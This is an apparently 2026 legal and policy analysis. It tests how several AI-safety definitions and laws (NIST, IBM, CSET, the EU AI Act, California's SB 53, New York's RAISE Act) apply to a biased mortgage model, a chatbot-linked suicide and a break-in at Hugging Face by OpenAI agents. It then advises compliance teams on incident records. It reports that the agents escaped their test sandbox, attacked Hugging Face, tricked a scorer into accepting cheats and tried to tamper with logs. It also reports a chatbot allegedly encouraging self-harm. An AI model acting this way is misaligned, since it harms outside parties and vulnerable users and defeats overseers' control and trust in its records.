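| Definition | Biased mortgage model | Death linked to a chatbot | Hugging Face break-in |
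|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's "safe" | Usually no: "life, health, property, or the environment" | Yes, if the "defined conditions" include vulnerable users | Probably: "property" |
| IBM's definition | Yes: "any potential harm" | Yes: "any potential harm" | Yes: "any potential harm" |
| CSET's 2021 definition | Yes, if the bias is "unintended" | Probably: "unintended behavior" | Yes: "unintended behavior" |
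| British institute's remit | No: "will not focus on bias" | Unclear: "security implications" | Yes: "security implications" |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Yes from December 2027, if a refusal breaches duties that protect fundamental rights | Probably, if the death is in the EU: "directly or indirectly leads to" | Unclear: serious harm to property, or a breach of fundamental rights duties |
| SB 53, "critical safety incident" | No: biased lending is not a listed cause | Probably not: "loss of control" | Disputed: "deceptive techniques" and "materially increased catastrophic risk" |
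| RAISE Act, "critical safety incident" | No: same wording as SB 53 | Probably not: same wording | Not in force in July 2026; the same dispute from January 2027 |

### The mortgage model

NIST deals with biased lending under fairness, so the bank's model can be unfair and still be "safe". A refusal might count as unsafe if it threatens something the applicant already owns. If a family loses its home after the model rejects its application to refinance the mortgage, the model has arguably endangered property. A first-time buyer who suffered the same discrimination would not have a safety complaint under NIST's definition.

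CSET's answer depends on intent, which can change while the software stays the same. The bank probably didn't intend the gap in approvals when it bought the model. If it measures the gap in March and still uses the model in April, the bias is harder to call unintended. This doesn't matter for research, but a regulator who adopted CSET's wording would give banks a reason not to measure the gap.

The British institute's present remit excludes bias as a focus, so the mortgage model is outside it however powerful the underlying AI is.

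The EU AI Act lists credit scoring among its sensitive uses, so the model would normally be high-risk once those rules apply. But the definition of a serious incident depends on a breach of someone's rights, and a gap in approval rates doesn't identify whose. The model refuses 440 of every 1,000 minority applicants and would refuse 300 at the majority's approval rate, but nobody can tell from these figures which 140 refusals are the excess. To decide whether a particular refusal was unlawful, the provider would need to examine the application and the bank's reasons.

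Under SB 53, even a very large loss from biased lending wouldn't count, because biased lending is not one of the causes the law lists. If a frontier model wrongly refused loans to 20,000 families and each lost $100,000 as a result, the total would be $2 billion, twice the law's threshold for property damage. New York's law doesn't list biased lending either.

### The death

NIST's definition covers danger to human life, so the main question is whether the "defined conditions" include a conversation with a teenager in distress. A developer could argue that they don't because its terms of service exclude such users. OpenAI would have trouble making that argument, because it builds protections for children and so evidently expects them to use its product.

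IBM's definition covers the death because it includes the broad phrase "any potential harm", although none of its six named risks clearly fits. A chatbot that encourages self-harm need not be biased, leak data, escape control or be attacked, and the user is not misusing it to hurt someone else.

CSET's definition is harder to apply because part of the behaviour may be intended. The states contend that ChatGPT's chatbots pretend to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on vulnerable people. If OpenAI trained the model to be agreeable, it wanted that agreeableness, even though it didn't want anyone to die. CSET's scheme covers this kind of failure, because the designers would have specified an agreeable assistant without adequately specifying when it should stop agreeing. Research on the problem would therefore probably count as safety research.

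The British institute's original remit mentioned psychological effects. Its present focus on "security implications" does not easily cover one person's suicide, unless the case is part of a wider pattern that the government regards as a threat. But the institute has studied sycophancy, which is close to the behaviour in the lawsuits, so its staff could investigate why chatbots behave this way without anyone deciding whether the death is a security matter.

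In the EU, a general-purpose chatbot would usually not be a high-risk system, but developers of models with systemic risk also have to report serious incidents. The dispute would be over whether the chatbot caused the death, since suicide rarely has a single cause. That link is easier to establish under EU law, which includes the word "indirectly", than under California law, which refers to a loss of control "causing" death.

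California's SB 53 presents another obstacle to covering a chatbot that coaches people to hurt themselves despite its safeguards. The law doesn't define "loss of control", so a lawyer could argue that OpenAI has lost control of such a chatbot. But OpenAI can still retrain the model, restrict it or switch it off, and most people would call that a dangerous product rather than one out of control. Even if 60 people died after 60 separate conversations, exceeding the law's threshold of 50, the deaths would probably not count as the "single incident" the law requires.

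The states can sue without settling any of this. Florida's case relies on a law against deceptive trade practices, public nuisance and OpenAI's duty of care to consumers, according to EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The deception claim depends mainly on what customers would understand when a company calls a chatbot safe. A parent is unlikely to take "safe" to mean a low risk of killing more than 50 people.

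### Whether SB 53 covered the break-in

The only official answer so far is that the break-in did not have to be reported under SB 53. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified at a state hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

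OpenAI appears not to have announced any SB 53 report. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. That contact may not have included an SB 53 report, and outsiders can't easily check because the public has no right to see such reports.

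Lawyers who examined the wording were less certain than Snow. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, July 2026) goes through the four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them require harms that the break-in did not cause. The remaining kind involves a model that deceives its developer, and it has three parts that must all be present.

1. **The model must use deceptive techniques to get round the developer's controls or monitoring.** In July, Arnold and Llerena didn't know whether the agents had hidden what they were doing. At the end of August, Greenblatt reported that agents had worked for days to trick the test's scorer into accepting cheats, and had tried to tamper with logs. This strengthens the case for deception. OpenAI could reply that a scorer measures performance and is not a control, although that reply works less well for the logs.
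2. **The deception must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".** KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That overstates the exclusion. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill, and the statute excludes only tests designed to bring out the deception. Arnold and Llerena think this part is arguably met.
3. **The incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest part to satisfy, because the break-in injured nobody, did limited financial damage and was a long way from mass casualties. On the other side, an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from control are two of the routes to disaster that SB 53 lists. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that capable agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

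METR published its report 16 days after the hearing, so the case for calling the break-in a reportable incident is stronger now than when Snow testified. It is still not clear, because the third part of the definition requires evidence about a much larger disaster. No state official appears to have said publicly that the break-in met the definition.

Arnold and Llerena's best criticism is that the law requires a developer to report only if it already knows that a model deceived someone and has become more dangerous. A government needs incident reports partly to find out whether either is true. They would require reports on events that reveal unexpected or dangerous capabilities, or a security failure, even when nobody is harmed. They would also let companies send a brief notice first and the details later.

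State senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the incident. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) concluded that California would need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

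SB 53, in the copy that AGORA publishes, already offers a partial remedy by requiring the state to accept incident reports from the public as well as from developers. An employee of Hugging Face could presumably have submitted one. But the Office of Emergency Services is only required to review developers' reports; the statute says it "may" review those from the public.

### The break-in under the other definitions

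NIST's definition applies under "defined conditions", which could be read to exclude this case, because OpenAI's conditions were an isolated test environment and the agents did the damage after leaving it. On that reading, a system could never be unsafe by escaping. That can't be what NIST wants, since its practical advice on safety includes being able to shut down a system that deviates from its intended function. Hugging Face's servers and private data are also property in an ordinary sense, though NIST doesn't define the word.

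OpenAI's agents took actions their developer didn't intend, which IBM classes as a safety problem, while Hugging Face suffered a cyberattack from outside, which IBM classes as a security problem. IBM's broad definition of AI safety still covers the whole event.

The incident fits CSET's definition even if OpenAI should have foreseen it. California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", but a foreseeable result can still be unintended. The incident also fits easily within the British institute's remit because it combines cyberattacks with loss of control. The institute had already tested the cyber skills of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved.

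It is less clear whether this harm meets the EU's definition. If the data concerned identifiable people, the agents' access to it might have breached EU privacy law, which protects a fundamental right. There may also have been serious harm to property, but OpenAI's description of "limited private data" isn't enough to judge how serious the damage was.

Another difficulty is that the Act excludes research models not yet on the market. OpenAI first described the more capable model as "pre-release", then clarified on 28 July that it was a research prototype never intended for release, which makes the exclusion more likely to apply. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and the exclusion wouldn't cover Sol if OpenAI had already put it on the EU market.

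### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November. The caption of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two older laws, not SB 53. Section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 of the Civil Code deals with ending public nuisances, which are conditions that harm the community at large. SB 53 could still play a part, because plaintiffs can use section 17200 to rely on violations of other statutes.

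These laws suit the state's aims better than SB 53 does. SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, whereas Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from those he considers risky, according to Boone. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment.

The complaint also rejects the idea that the agents simply went rogue, and blames OpenAI for removing protections during testing and missing earlier signs that agents had escaped. This shifts the argument from the models' behavior to the company's, which METR's investigators had agreed to leave out.

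OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also points to the reports it published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. The first argument doesn't answer an accusation of deception, because other companies could have the same technical problem without making the same promises.

Bonta called the break-in one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). In August a coalition of attorneys general had already written to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warning that the company might have violated consumer protection and data-privacy laws, according to passages quoted in City & State PA (2026). A finding that the break-in was not a "critical safety incident" would therefore remove very little of OpenAI's legal risk.

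### What a compliance team must record

A company that records safety incidents in a single yes-or-no field will get some of these answers wrong. Its team should first describe the event without the disputed terms, recording what the system did, which model it ran on, whether the use was internal, who suffered harm, and how much. If California's law applies, the company's incident report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use.

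The team then needs to record a separate decision for each law or contract. Each entry should quote the deciding words, list the evidence on both sides, name who made the decision and state what new fact would change it. An entry for the break-in on 4 August 2026 might have read: "SB 53: not reportable on present evidence. No death or injury. Deception not yet known; reopen when METR reports." The team would have had to reopen that entry on 26 August.

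That procedure matters legally in California, where a large frontier developer must publish how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and then follow what it has published. A company could therefore break the law by ignoring its own classification method, even if the incident turned out not to be reportable.

Dates need care because different laws count deadlines from different events. OpenAI's August account dates the first security alert to 19 July and the connection with Hugging Face to 20 July, after which OpenAI notified Hugging Face. California's complaint says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. An internal team had also noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May.

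If the break-in was reportable and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, California's 15-day reporting deadline would have been 4 August. New York's 72-hour deadline would have been 23 July if its law had been in force. But *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes a "reasonable belief" test in the New York law, under which the 72 hours could have started earlier. The team should record who knew what on each date, including warnings that nobody understood at the time.

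It should also record where each fact came from. Agents tried to tamper with logs in this case, so logs they could have changed are weaker evidence than logs they could not.

Some events should be reported even if they don't qualify as incidents. Large frontier developers must send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. If the break-in changed OpenAI's assessment of its internal models, the summary should include that change. A company that did no assessment would have nothing to summarise, so the team should record why it decided for or against one.

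A bank with the mortgage model needs different entries: approval rates for each group, the date it first noticed the gap, the reasons for individual refusals, and its reasons for keeping or changing the model. It should not copy "no safety incident" from a supplier's SB 53 file, because that law doesn't cover biased lending.

Public statements need the same care. A company can defend the statement "This was not a critical safety incident under SB 53" by pointing to the statute's words. "Our system is safe" is a much wider claim, and OpenAI is now in court partly because several states say that customers relied on it.
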